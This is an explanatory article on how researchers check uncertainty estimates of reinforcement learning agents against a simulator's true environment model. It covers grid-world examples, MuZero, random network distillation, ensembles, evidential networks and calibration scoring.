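# Validating uncertainty estimates with the true environment model in agents that learn from scratch

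## Learned models, uncertainty and learning from scratch

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many agents also learn a model, which predicts what will follow from an action, and use it to plan. A model learned from limited experience is wrong in places, so researchers often add an uncertainty estimator, which outputs a number for how uncertain each prediction is. Researchers can't look up the correct value of that number, but much of this research happens in simulators, where they can compare the agent's predictions with the simulator's own rules, the true model of the environment.

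Such a check is needed because several different faults can give an exploring agent the same flat learning curve. Suppose an agent is meant to seek out the parts of a maze it does not yet understand, but it has not found the exit after a million steps. Its estimator may assign low uncertainty to corridors the agent has never entered. Or the estimator may work, but the planner fails to carry the uncertainty about a distant corridor back to the agent's current choice. Both could also work while the agent gives uncertainty so little weight that it stays beside a small prize near the entrance.

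### A small grid world

As an example, an agent moves on a grid of four rows and four columns. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. Here it is the square the agent stands on, so the grid has 16 states. The actions are up, down, left and right, and a transition is the step from one state to the next. After every action the environment returns a numerical reward, which is 1 when the agent reaches the treasure in the bottom right corner and 0 otherwise. Reaching the treasure ends the episode. When the agent tries to move right from the one icy square, it succeeds half the time and slides down the other half. The true model consists of the rules for next states and rewards.

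The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there if it follows a given policy, a rule for choosing actions. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a square next to the treasure has value 1 under the best policy, and a square three moves away has value 0.9² = 0.81. The top left corner, six moves away, has a value of about 0.59 if the route avoids the ice.

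Tree search plans ahead by using a model to predict where each of the four actions would lead, then where each action would lead from there. There are 64 possible sequences of three moves and 4,096 of six. Monte Carlo tree search limits the computation by simulating a limited number of paths. It favors branches that have looked good so far or that it has rarely tried, estimates the value at the end of each path, and averages the results back to the current state. The search also counts its simulated moves. These counts are easy to confuse with visit counts, which record how often a state, or a state and action together, has occurred in the agent's real experience. A move that the agent has never made has a visit count of zero, even if the search has simulated it 800 times.

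### Known rules and learned rules

An agent acting in the world must continue from the state its last action led to. With a model, it can return to the same state and try another action, or query any state and action in any order. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, define a model as this reversible access to the environment's dynamics. The simplest learned model is a table of frequencies. If the agent has tried to move right from the ice four times and slid down three times, the table gives sliding down a probability of 3/4, although the true probability is 1/2. In larger worlds, a neural network replaces the table and generalizes, sometimes wrongly, to states the agent has not seen.

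DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero show what changes when an agent has to learn its model. AlphaZero combines Monte Carlo tree search with a neural network that proposes moves and estimates values. Its designers gave it the rules, but it started from random play and went on to play 100 games against the champion chess program Stockfish without losing one (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its successor, MuZero, plans without being given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) lists the three ways AlphaZero's search uses the rules: to compute the position after a move, to list the legal moves, and to recognize the end of a game. Inside MuZero's search, a learned network does all three. The environment still supplies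 the legal moves only at the root of the tree, which is the position actually on the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go, and set what was then a record on 57 Atari video games.

MuZero's model has three networks. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third predicts a policy and a value from any hidden state. Training runs the model forward for five steps along actions that the agent really took, and penalizes errors in reward, value and policy. The training objective doesn't require a hidden state to resemble the board. On the grid, two squares with identical prospects could share one hidden state, and no part of it has to encode a row or a column. MuZero's predicted states can't be compared with the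 true ones by subtraction, because the true model returns a square and MuZero's model returns a vector with no agreed meaning.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder network along with MuZero to turn its hidden states back into boards and screens, so that they could be compared with the real ones. In Go and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded positions followed the real ones even over long simulations, with some blur. In three Atari games, the decoded screens deteriorated badly beyond five steps, which was how far ahead the model predicted in training. Errors were also larger on positions from early in training, which had become unfamiliar to the finished network. MuZero still played well because averaging over many simulated paths corrected part of the error, though very large search trees made its play worse.

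Moerland and colleagues remark that methods with a known model can ignore model uncertainty, but other parts of the agent can still be uncertain. AlphaZero, for example, learns its value estimates from a limited number of games. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* that such estimates stay uncertain even when the agent knows the rules perfectly.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

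The icy square involves both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. The standard error of the agent's estimate of the sliding probability falls from 0.25 after four attempts to 0.025 after 400. This reduction is in epistemic uncertainty, which is due to limited data. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the agent has a 50% chance of sliding on each attempt, however often it tries.

An agent should explore only where its uncertainty comes from too little data. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard example of what goes wrong otherwise, the "noisy TV". An agent that earns a bonus for every error in predicting its next observation will settle in front of a screen showing static, because its predictions there never improve. On the grid, it would keep returning to the ice. The paper traces prediction error to four sources: too little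 data, random outcomes, a network that lacks the information or capacity the task needs, and training that fails to find the best fit the network could represent.

Oren and colleagues follow a common convention and measure epistemic uncertainty as the variance across predictions that are consistent with the agent's data. If many different models fit everything the agent has seen but disagree about a particular square, the data do not yet determine what happens there. The methods below approximate this variance using very different amounts of computation.

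### Four estimators

Visit counts are the oldest and most transparent way to estimate uncertainty. An agent that has been in a state n times assigns it an uncertainty, or an exploration bonus, of 1/n or 1/√n. The 1/√n form shrinks at the same rate as the standard error in the ice example. On a grid of 16 squares, this method is hard to improve on. In a video game, almost every screen differs from all earlier ones by at least one pixel, so nearly all counts are 0 or 1 and carry little information. Researchers then group similar states under one count, or derive "pseudo-counts" from a learned estimate of how common a state is, and the quality of the count depends on the quality of the grouping.

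Ensemble disagreement uses several networks that learn the same prediction task. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020), which introduced the exploration method Plan2Explore, explains that the networks differ on unfamiliar inputs because they start from different random weights and see the data in a different order, and that they converge once the relevant data arrive. The variance across their predicted averages serves as the uncertainty estimate. Because each network learns the average outcome, their predictions should converge even on the ice, where single outcomes never become predictable. *InDRiVE* (2025) builds a driving agent's ensemble from small predictors on top of a shared world model, and blocks the ensemble's training signal from reaching that model so that disagreement reflects missing data and not a change in the representation. *EpicWorldModel* (2026)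 avoids separate networks by drawing several samples from one stochastic model. Such samples can also spread out where the world itself is random, and the paper treats the spread as a practical exploration bonus, not as an estimate of entropy. In any ensemble, networks with the same design can learn the same wrong generalization and therefore agree on a wrong prediction.

Random network distillation (RND) needs only two networks: one that keeps its random initial weights, and one trained to reproduce the first one's output on the observations the agent collects. The trained network's error becomes small on familiar inputs and stays high on unfamiliar ones. Burda and colleagues checked this on images of handwritten digits by training the second network mostly on zeros, plus varying numbers of examples of another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell with more examples. Since the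 random network always gives the same output for the same input, randomness in the target cannot keep the error high. With the error as an exploration bonus, their agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards lie hundreds of steps apart.

RND tests only whether an observation looks familiar and ignores what an action does. For years it was unclear what its error measured. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu et al., 2026) proved that for infinitely wide networks, the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble, up to a constant factor. The formula for that variance contains the training inputs but not their targets. In this idealized limit, both methods' uncertainty estimates therefore depend on where the data lie but not on how complex the target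 function is. Practical networks are finite and learn features, so the equivalence may hold only roughly for them.

The uncertainty Bellman equation does a different job. Counts, ensembles and RND give local uncertainty, about one reward or one next state, while a decision depends on value uncertainty, about everything that follows. The ordinary Bellman equation computes a value by adding the reward now to the discounted value of the next state. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) sets up a similar recursion for uncertainty:

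u(s, a) = η(s, a) + γ² · E[u(s′, a′)]

Here η is the local uncertainty of taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the actions a′ that the policy may choose there. The discount factor is squared because u is a bound on a variance, and multiplying a quantity by 0.9 multiplies its variance by 0.81. If an untried move with local uncertainty 1 lies behind three moves that the agent knows perfectly, it adds 0.81³, or about 0.53, to the uncertainty of the first move, so it can influence the agent's current choice. Oren and colleagues compute a similar sum along each path of a search tree. They assume that errors in predicted rewards at different steps are independent, which would be false for a network that makes the same mistake in every corridor. Errors in η also carry over into u, because the equation only adds up discounted local estimates.

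### What the estimates are for

To explore, the agent ranks actions optimistically, by estimated value plus β times the standard deviation of that estimate, where β sets the weight given to uncertainty. This bonus favors uncertain actions and shrinks as the agent tries them. To be cautious, the agent instead subtracts a penalty for uncertainty or avoids states where a bad outcome is too likely. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes a cautious design in which a policy maximizes reward subject to safety constraints derived from the model's uncertainty bounds.

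Uncertainty estimates are also useful in planning, because planners tend to exploit a model's mistakes. If a learned model wrongly predicts that walking into a certain wall leads to the treasure, a thorough search will find and select that plan. More generally, Oren and colleagues note that the values in the search tree converge to those of the best policy in the model, and where the model is inaccurate, that policy may be arbitrarily bad in the real environment. The agent in *Learning to Plan Optimistically* (2020) trains on the average prediction of an ensemble, which reduces the influence of any single network's quirks, and uses the ensemble's disagreement to decide where to explore.

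For exploration, ranking the uncertainty estimates correctly is nearly enough. If every standard deviation is ten times too large, dividing β by ten restores the behavior. A safety constraint also needs the scale to be right, so an estimator that works well for exploration can be dangerous when used for safety.

### Why the data contain no correct answer

An agent's experience is a list of entries, each with a state, an action, a reward and a next state. The recorded next states can be used to check the agent's predictions, but not its uncertainty estimates, because no entry records how uncertain the agent should have been. The size of the prediction error is an unreliable substitute. On the ice, an agent with perfect knowledge of the probabilities still mispredicts half the outcomes, while a model without relevant data can guess right by chance. On squares that the agent has never visited,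 where it most needs the estimate to guide exploration, there is no error to measure.

The correct level of uncertainty also changes as the agent learns. The agent should be highly uncertain about a step on the first day and have low uncertainty after a thousand repetitions, even though the environment has not changed. The correct level also depends on what the agent can reasonably assume about places it has not seen. If it has grounds to believe that all corridors are alike, it can be confident about a new one.

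### Learning from scratch

An agent learns from scratch, or *tabula rasa*, if it learns only from interaction with its environment, without being given the environment's dynamics, demonstrations or other task knowledge. The term is also used more loosely. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero *tabula rasa* although they state that it knows the rules, and MuZero comes closer to the strict definition. Uncertainty estimates matter more when an agent has less prior knowledge. It must decide for itself what to try if it has no demonstrations to copy, and if it isn't given the rules, it must plan with a model whose errors it can judge only from its own experience.

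Interest in such agents has grown since Silver and Sutton (2025) argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human-made data are running out as a source of progress and that future agents will learn predominantly from their own interaction with the world. They propose that an agent build a world model, plan with it, and keep correcting it as new experience comes in. Such an agent may still start with some human data. AlphaProof, a mathematics system that is one of their main examples, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by humans before it generated a hundred million more.

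Both men have since founded companies on the idea. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, which aims at superintelligence through reinforcement learning, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, state the idea in its strictest form, as a system that discovers all its knowledge through its own experience, with no pre-training. Sutton founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed in July 2026. The lab's agents are to learn from each moment of experience as it happens, without storing past data to train on again, according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* outlines the design behind Sutton's plans, an agent with a learned model in which every component keeps learning. Sutton said in Shanghai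 that July that nobody can build it yet and that general intelligence may take another 5, 10 or 20 years, according to a Chinese news report by 胡 (2026), *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*.

Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents of this kind mastered simulators but did not progress to open-ended problems in the real world. A health assistant or a laboratory agent, two of the uses they have in mind, will not have code that contains the true rules of its environment. The work on MuZero and RND used games, where the agent's code could access the true rules with a function call.

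## What the true model can and cannot tell about an uncertainty estimate

The function call that exposes a game's true rules returns the next state and reward, or their probabilities. A researcher can compare these with the agent's prediction to learn how wrong the agent was. This comparison alone can't establish how uncertain the agent should have been, because that also depends on the agent's data and prior assumptions. Anyone validating an uncertainty estimate must therefore first choose whether to compare it with the agent's error or with the uncertainty the agent should have had.

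### Error and uncertainty

Suppose an action succeeds with true probability 0.7, and the agent has tried it ten times. Before the first try, the agent had no reason to favor one success probability over another, so its prior distribution over that probability is uniform between 0 and 1. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the results to give a posterior distribution. After s successes and f failures, the posterior is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), which has mean (s + 1)/(s + f + 2).

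If seven tries succeed, the observed frequency is 0.7 and the agent's estimate has no error. The correct posterior is still Beta(8, 4), with a standard deviation of 0.13, because ten tries can't distinguish a success probability of 0.7 from one of 0.6 or 0.8. If only four tries succeed, the posterior is Beta(5, 7), with mean 0.42 and standard deviation 0.14. The true probability is then about two standard deviations from the mean, even though the agent computed its posterior correctly. The agent was unlucky, since four or fewer successes happen in about one of every 21 such runs.

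One run therefore can't show whether an estimator is sound. A faulty estimator that always reports a standard deviation of 0.04 would look excellent after seven successes, while a sound one would look overconfident after four successes. An estimator that always reports 0.3 would pass both times. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) makes the same argument about statistical software. With a single known truth, correct code can seem to fail on unlucky data, and code that exaggerates the spread can seem to work.

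The success probability also contains no information about the size of the dataset or the prior, either of which can change the correct standard deviation while the true model stays the same. After 70 successes in 100 tries, the estimate is again 0.7 and the error again zero, but the correct standard deviation is 0.045. If the agent has already learned on many similar squares that the action works about 70% of the time, so that its prior is Beta(70, 30), then seven successes in ten tries leave a standard deviation of 0.04, which is what the faulty estimator reported.

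Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, separate three quantities that researchers have used as the correct epistemic uncertainty. One is the prediction's error against the single real truth. Another is the spread of the posterior. The one they recommend is posterior excess risk, the error the agent should expect when it averages over every truth that its data leave plausible. For squared errors,

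excess risk = posterior variance + (posterior mean − prediction)²

The last term matters when the agent's prediction differs from what its data support, for example because a network failed to fit them. The following table gives the three quantities for the action above. Its last row adds a network that has seen seven successes but still predicts 0.5.

| Data | Prediction | Squared error against 0.7 | Posterior variance | Posterior excess risk |
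|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.045 |

The squared error varies by chance, and the posterior variance doesn't account for the network's failure to learn. Excess risk avoids both problems, but computing it requires a posterior, which the true model of one environment doesn't provide.

### What a simulator can supply

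A simulator can still supply more than the next state. Each kind of truth answers a different question:

| What the researcher obtains | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The true next state and reward, or their distribution | How wrong is this prediction, and how much of the outcome is chance? |
| The identity of the real state | How often has the agent been here? |
| Exact values | How wrong is the agent's estimate of future reward? |
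| Many fresh datasets for retraining | How much do predictions depend on the luck of the data, and how often do the stated intervals contain the truth? |
| An exact posterior, if the environment comes from a known prior | How uncertain should the agent be, given its data? |

The full distribution of next states is more informative than a single next state because it separates error from chance. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026) show this benefit on images in *Beyond the Loss Curve*. They trained a generative model on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, then treated it as the true source of images, so they could compute the exact probability of each class for any image it generates. This let them split a classifier's loss into an unavoidable part and a gap between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones. As the training set grew from 100 to 40,000 images, the gap fell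 from 0.160 to 0.026 for one standard network, but only from 0.131 to 0.117 for a vision transformer. The gap kept shrinking even when the total loss seemed to have leveled off.

Khorasani and colleagues call this gap "epistemic", but it measures error against one fixed truth. A classifier that happened to guess the right probabilities after ten images would have a gap of zero, even though ten images are too few to justify confidence in them. A high uncertainty estimate would therefore be correct, but comparing it with the gap would count it as an error.

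The true model identifies each state, so the researcher can count visits exactly, even where two screens differ by a few pixels or the agent's own representation merges two squares. These counts measure how much direct evidence the agent has about a state, but converting them into a correct uncertainty requires assumptions about how similar the states are. The researcher can also compute true values, by solving the Bellman equation on a small grid or averaging many simulated rollouts in a larger world, and use them to measure the error of a value estimate. A similar calculation gives the exact variance of the future reward.

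### What the oracle adds to held-out transitions

A researcher without a simulator can hold back some of the agent's recorded transitions and test its predictions on them. This takes little effort and works in the real world, but it leaves out every state the agent has never visited. With the true model, the researcher can place the environment in any state, try any action there, and repeat the same action from the same state as often as needed.

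Repeating an action from the same state helps even in familiar places. Suppose the agent gives an action a 50% chance of success on each of a thousand squares, and the held-out record has one outcome per square, half of them successes. The action may succeed half the time on every square, or it may always succeed on 500 squares and never on the others, in which case the agent has failed to learn which are which. One outcome per square can't distinguish these cases. With two independent outcomes per square, the pair would match on about half the squares in the first case and on all of them in the second. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) develops this idea into a method, with guarantees, for separating chance from ignorance. The method's main limitation is that it needs several independent labels for the same input, which ordinary datasets rarely contain.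 A simulator that can return to a state can produce them on demand.

Another weakness of held-out data is that errors at different test points can be linked, and knowing the true model doesn't fix this by itself. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2021), in *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?*, illustrate the problem with a line through the origin whose slope the learner must estimate. Suppose a perfect procedure produces intervals that contain the true slope 95% of the time. If the interval from one dataset contains the slope, the true line lies within the resulting bounds everywhere; if not, it lies outside them everywhere except at the origin. A researcher who knew the true line and checked the bounds at many other points would therefore find that they contained it 100% or 0% of the time, not 95%. An agent's errors can be linked in the same way. If it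 has the wrong probability of sliding on ice, it will be wrong on every icy square, and testing a thousand of them won't average out the error.

They address this by generating many datasets, retraining on each, and computing the coverage separately for each input. Coverage is the fraction of runs in which the stated interval contains the truth. For the action with success probability 0.7, an interval of two standard deviations on either side of the posterior mean contains the truth in about 92% of runs of ten tries. The faulty estimator always reports 0.04, and its interval around the observed frequency contains the truth in only 27% of runs, so repeating the test reveals a fault that a single lucky run had hidden.

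Sluijterman and colleagues compared two ways of getting intervals from neural networks. The bootstrap trains many networks on random resamples of the data. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and switches off random parts of it for each prediction. In one test, training points were scarce in the middle of the input range, and the intervals were supposed to contain 80% of new observations. Dropout came closer to that target on held-out data, where its intervals covered 83.1% and the bootstrap's covered 86.8%. But dropout's intervals for the true function were narrow where data were scarce and wide where data were plentiful, the reverse of what an exploring agent needs. The bootstrap's intervals widened where data were scarce. The held-out score favored the worse method because noise in the observations hid the mistakes about the function.

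Some researchers use proxy tests instead. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues added four uncertainty methods to a standard game-playing agent and checked, among other things, whether epistemic uncertainty was higher in random or perturbed environments than in the training environment. This test is useful because a deployed agent should notice unfamiliar surroundings, but it is weaker evidence that the estimate's value is accurate.

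An experiment with wine data by Wizgall and colleagues shows how fragile such evidence can be. They trained 17 methods on white wines and ranked them by how well their uncertainty detected red ones. When the red wines lay far from the training data, this ranking closely matched the ranking by agreement with the correct uncertainty. When they matched red and white wines for distance from the training data, the two rankings no longer agreed. Ensembles were then best at detecting red wines, although other methods tracked the correct uncertainty within the white-wine data far more closely.

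### Retraining as a reference

Fresh datasets can also serve as a standard for estimators that output an entire distribution. An evidential network is a single network that returns, for each input, the parameters of a distribution over probabilities, which researchers call second-order uncertainty. For the action above, it should return something like Beta(8, 4).

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) tests whether evidential networks return the right spread by comparing them with a reference distribution. A researcher builds this distribution by drawing many training sets of the same size, training an ordinary network on each, and recording the networks' predictions for one input. If the predictions range from 0.5 to 0.8 depending on the training set, an evidential network trained on one of those sets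 should show a similar spread.

In their main experiment, the input x was a number between 0 and 0.5, and the outcome was a success with probability 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), which rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and falls back. They used training sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 points, and redrew the training data 100 times to build the reference. They measured the distance between the two distributions at 100 points between 0 and 1, half of them in a region without training data. The evidential networks were far from the reference in both regions.

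Much of the failure comes from how these networks are trained. One training method computes the loss for every success probability in the network's distribution and averages the losses. For the usual loss functions, concentrating the distribution at its mean never increases this average, so training pushes the width toward zero even when data are scarce. In the experiment, the resulting bounds were very narrow. Another method averages the probabilities before it computes the loss. Beta(8, 4) and Beta(80, 40) both predict success with probability 2/3, so they receive the same loss on single outcomes. Their standard deviations are 0.13 and 0.04, but the loss does not favor the correct width. When the researchers trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 points, the parameters varied widely between runs.

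Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the distribution from becoming too narrow. Jürgens and colleagues proved that the strength of this penalty fixes the total uncertainty on the training points, regardless of how much uncertainty the data justify. None of the six strengths they tried, from zero to 0.5, brought the networks close to the reference. They proved a mismatch for some penalty strengths, and *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024), a critique from the same month, finds one for every strength.

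Evidential networks may still rank inputs usefully by uncertainty, which would explain their good results at detecting unfamiliar data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, accepts the criticism and keeps the method only as a heuristic, with a penalty and early stopping to prevent collapse.

Jürgens and colleagues warn that the reference distribution depends on the network, the loss and the optimizer, and isn't necessarily the true epistemic uncertainty. It also describes a typical dataset of a given size, while the agent needs the uncertainty that follows from the dataset it has. In the example with ten tries, the sampling spread of the observed frequency is 0.145 in every run, however lucky or unlucky.

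Reinforcement learning complicates this because the agent's actions determine its data. If a researcher reruns the whole agent, each run may visit different squares, so the spread of predictions for one square mixes differences in chance outcomes with differences in route. The researcher can instead fix the visited states and actions and redraw only the outcomes. In a maze without chance, however, this produces the same data every time, so the data contribute no spread, even for corridors the agent has never entered and should be very uncertain about.

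### What spread leaves out

A predictor that ignores its data and always answers 0.5 has no sampling spread, but it is wrong by 0.2 about the action above. This error is bias, a systematic deviation that remains after averaging over many training runs. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) argues that the common estimators of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they leave out bias and capture only part of the variance.

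The variance comes from both the random sample of data and the randomness in training, which is due to the initial weights and the training order. The members of an ordinary ensemble all train on the same data, so their disagreement reflects only the randomness in training. Jiménez and colleagues measured both sources by drawing 20 datasets and training 10 networks on each. The data came from a curve that oscillates quickly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and varies smoothly on the right, where the data are noisy.

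With 100 training points, the reference variance over all 200 networks was 0.041, while the variance of an ensemble of ten was 0.007. The ensemble's systematic error averaged 0.15, nearly twice the standard deviation implied by its variance. With 500 points, the ensemble's variance was 0.004, against a reference of 0.013, and its systematic error was still 0.10, again larger than the implied standard deviation. Two approximate Bayesian methods instead overestimated the variance, giving 2.1 and 4.2 with 100 points, at least 50 times the reference. The paper's advice to treat such estimates as lower bounds is therefore unsafe for some methods.

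Bias also distorts the noise estimate. Many networks predict both a mean and a noise variance, and learn the variance from their own errors. If the mean is systematically wrong, the expected variance estimate is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. On the left of the curve, where the real noise was close to zero, the ensemble's noise estimate was substantial and its epistemic uncertainty was low. An exploring agent with this fault would mistake a learnable part of its world for noise and stop investigating it, which is the opposite of getting stuck in front of a noisy TV. Comparing the estimate with the true model reveals this mistake directly, because the true model contains the real amount of randomness.

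The larger benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues suggests that the problem is general. They kept the real inputs of 13 public datasets but generated new outcomes from known priors, so they could compute the correct posterior. They compared 17 methods on 312 tasks. Rank correlation with posterior excess risk ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and every method agreed more closely with posterior variance than with excess risk. All the methods agreed only weakly with the error measured against the one real truth. A researcher who had only that error would have given low scores to even the methods that best estimated the correct uncertainty.

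### Environments from a known prior

The exact posterior is available when the researcher chooses the prior and draws the environments from it. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), the hidden weights of each regression task come from a normal distribution, so a formula gives the exact Bayesian prediction, which the paper compares with a transformer's. *PosteriorBench* (2026) applies the approach to physical problems such as underground carbon storage, where several quite different states of the ground can fit the same few measurements. It scores each method by how well the method's whole distribution matches a reference posterior.

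If the prior is known, a method's posteriors can be tested even without a formula for the correct posterior. Simulation-based calibration, introduced by Talts and colleagues, repeatedly draws a true value from the prior, generates data from it, computes a posterior with the method being tested, and records the share of that posterior below the true value. In the example of the ten tries, each repetition would start with a new success probability between 0 and 1. If the posteriors are correct, the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true value falls in each tenth of the posterior in a tenth of the runs. Shares that cluster near 0 and 1 mean that the posteriors are too narrow, and shares that cluster in the middle mean that they are too wide. The unlucky run with four successes, in which 98% of the posterior lies below 0.7, is unremarkable among thousands of runs. *Approximate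 posterior recalibration* (2026) uses such simulations to correct faulty intervals as well as detect them.

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) applies the same principle to deep learning. It creates each environment by drawing the weights of a small neural network at random. This network assigns every point on a plane a probability of belonging to one of two classes. The learning method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labeled points, then predicts the labels of new points. To score it, the testbed divides the probability that the true environment gives to the new labels by the probability that the method gave them, and averages the logarithm of this ratio, so lower is better. The testbed repeats this for ten environments at each combination of three noise levels and seven training set sizes.

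In each environment, the score measures error against a known truth. Exact Bayesian inference would achieve the lowest possible average score over environments, so the average also reflects the quality of the uncertainty estimate. An overconfident method will sometimes score well by luck, but over many environments it will score worse than exact inference. Exact inference takes too much computation for these networks, so the lowest attainable average is unknown. The Testbed can therefore rank methods but can't determine how far the best one is from exact inference.

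Osband and colleagues also score joint predictions, which cover several labels at once. They illustrate the reason with two coins, one known to be fair and the other equally likely to have two heads or two tails. For a single toss, the correct prediction is 50% heads for either coin. For two tosses, the fair coin gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 25%, while the trick coin gives 50% to two heads and 50% to two tails. Suppose the trick coin comes up heads ten times. A method that treats the tosses as independent gives this result a probability of 1 in 1,024, while a method that accounts for its uncertainty about the coin gives it 1 in 2. Only the second method's predictions reflect that one toss of the trick coin would reveal which kind it is, and that a toss of the fair coin would provide no new information about that coin.

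The Testbed compared seven methods. Their scores on single labels were almost the same, between 0.122 and 0.130 (lower is better). On ten labels at once, an ordinary single network scored 1.367, dropout 1.347 and a standard ensemble 1.356. Adding a fixed random function to each ensemble member, which keeps the members' predictions different where there are no data, improved the score to 1.015. The best score, 0.947, came from a sampling method that needs orders of magnitude more computation.

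A second experiment tested whether these differences affected decisions by having each method choose 50,000 times among 1,000 actions with unknown rewards. The reward that each method missed was highly correlated with its score on joint predictions, but not significantly correlated with its score on single ones. The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the activation functions and sizes of the networks that generated the environments. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) later found the same link between joint predictions and decisions. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) uses the Testbed as a quick check on a new design, which attaches a small network to an ordinary one. The design made better joint predictions with less computation.

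For an exploring agent, the joint prediction is about whether surprises in two corridors are likely to occur together. Checking one state at a time can't detect a failure in this prediction, and a standard ensemble would pass such a check. The Testbed's conditions are favorable, though, because Osband and colleagues tuned every method's settings on the benchmark's score and used networks much like those that generated the environments.

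A single video game doesn't come with a prior over environments. Researchers can instead generate random mazes and compute the exact posterior, which is what an agent should believe if it knew how the generator works. An agent that learns from scratch lacks this knowledge. If every maze has exactly one exit, the exact posterior rules out further exits once the agent has found one, but the agent still has good reason to keep looking. A mismatch between the agent's uncertainty and the exact posterior may therefore come from missing prior knowledge rather than a bad estimator. Telling the agent how the generator works would remove the mismatch, but it would also give the agent knowledge about its task that it hadn't learned from experience.

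## Scoring uncertainty about a single step

Without an exact posterior, researchers usually compare an agent's uncertainty with its errors over thousands of predictions, since a single error is weak evidence. Errors should tend to be larger where the agent is more uncertain, and intervals should contain the true value about as often as their stated probability.

### The procedure

For predictions of one step, the test has six parts:

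1. Freeze the agent by saving its learned model, its uncertainty estimator and its data.
2. Choose a set of test states and actions.
3. Query the learned model at each of them and record the prediction and the stated uncertainty.
4. Put the simulator in the same state, take the same action, and record the true next state and reward. If the outcome depends on chance, repeat this many times.
5. Compute the error of the prediction, or the distance between the predicted and the true distribution.
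6. Compare the errors with the stated uncertainties over the whole set.

The agent must be frozen during the test because the correct uncertainty changes as the agent learns, so each result applies to one moment in training. The test transitions must also stay out of the agent's memory, or the agent will learn from them.

The error in step 5 has to match the kind of uncertainty. If an agent puts the probability of sliding on the ice at 3/4 and the true probability is 1/2, its epistemic uncertainty should be compared with the difference of 1/4, because the outcome of a single attempt also depends on chance. An estimate that covers both chance and missing data should be compared with single outcomes. In a simulator without chance, the distance between the predicted and the true next state is enough if the researcher first puts quantities such as joint angles and speeds on a common scale.

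Simple mistakes in this procedure can make a model look overconfident. Singh's *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined the published code of the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot. The evaluation code gave the model the action from one step too early, which raised its one-step error by 55%.

### Four scores

Suppose an estimator outputs standard deviations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for five predictions, and the actual errors are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. The estimator ranks the predictions correctly by error, but every standard deviation is too small by a factor of three.

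Rank correlation compares only the order of two sets of numbers. Spearman's version replaces each number with its rank, then computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. It is 1 if the orders agree, near 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here it is 1, and it would still be 1 if the stated deviations were a thousand times too small. Pearson's correlation, which uses the numbers themselves, is also 1 here, and multiplying the deviations by a positive constant would not change it.

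The standardized error is the error divided by the stated deviation, and it is 3 in all five cases. If the stated deviations are right, the root mean square of the standardized errors over many states is close to 1. Here it is 3, so the stated deviations are too small by a factor of three. But a value near 1 can also come from deviations that are too small in some states and too large in others.

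Interval calibration compares the stated probability of an interval with its coverage, the share of true outcomes that fall inside it. If errors follow a normal distribution, 68% of them should lie within one stated standard deviation and 95% within two. In the example, none lies within two. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a model can be calibrated and still be useless, for example if it gives every transition the same average probability. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that good overall coverage can also hide failures in rare but dangerous situations. If ten of a thousand test states lie at the edge of a cliff, 95% intervals can miss the true outcome in 50 states and still have the right coverage, and those 50 may include all ten.

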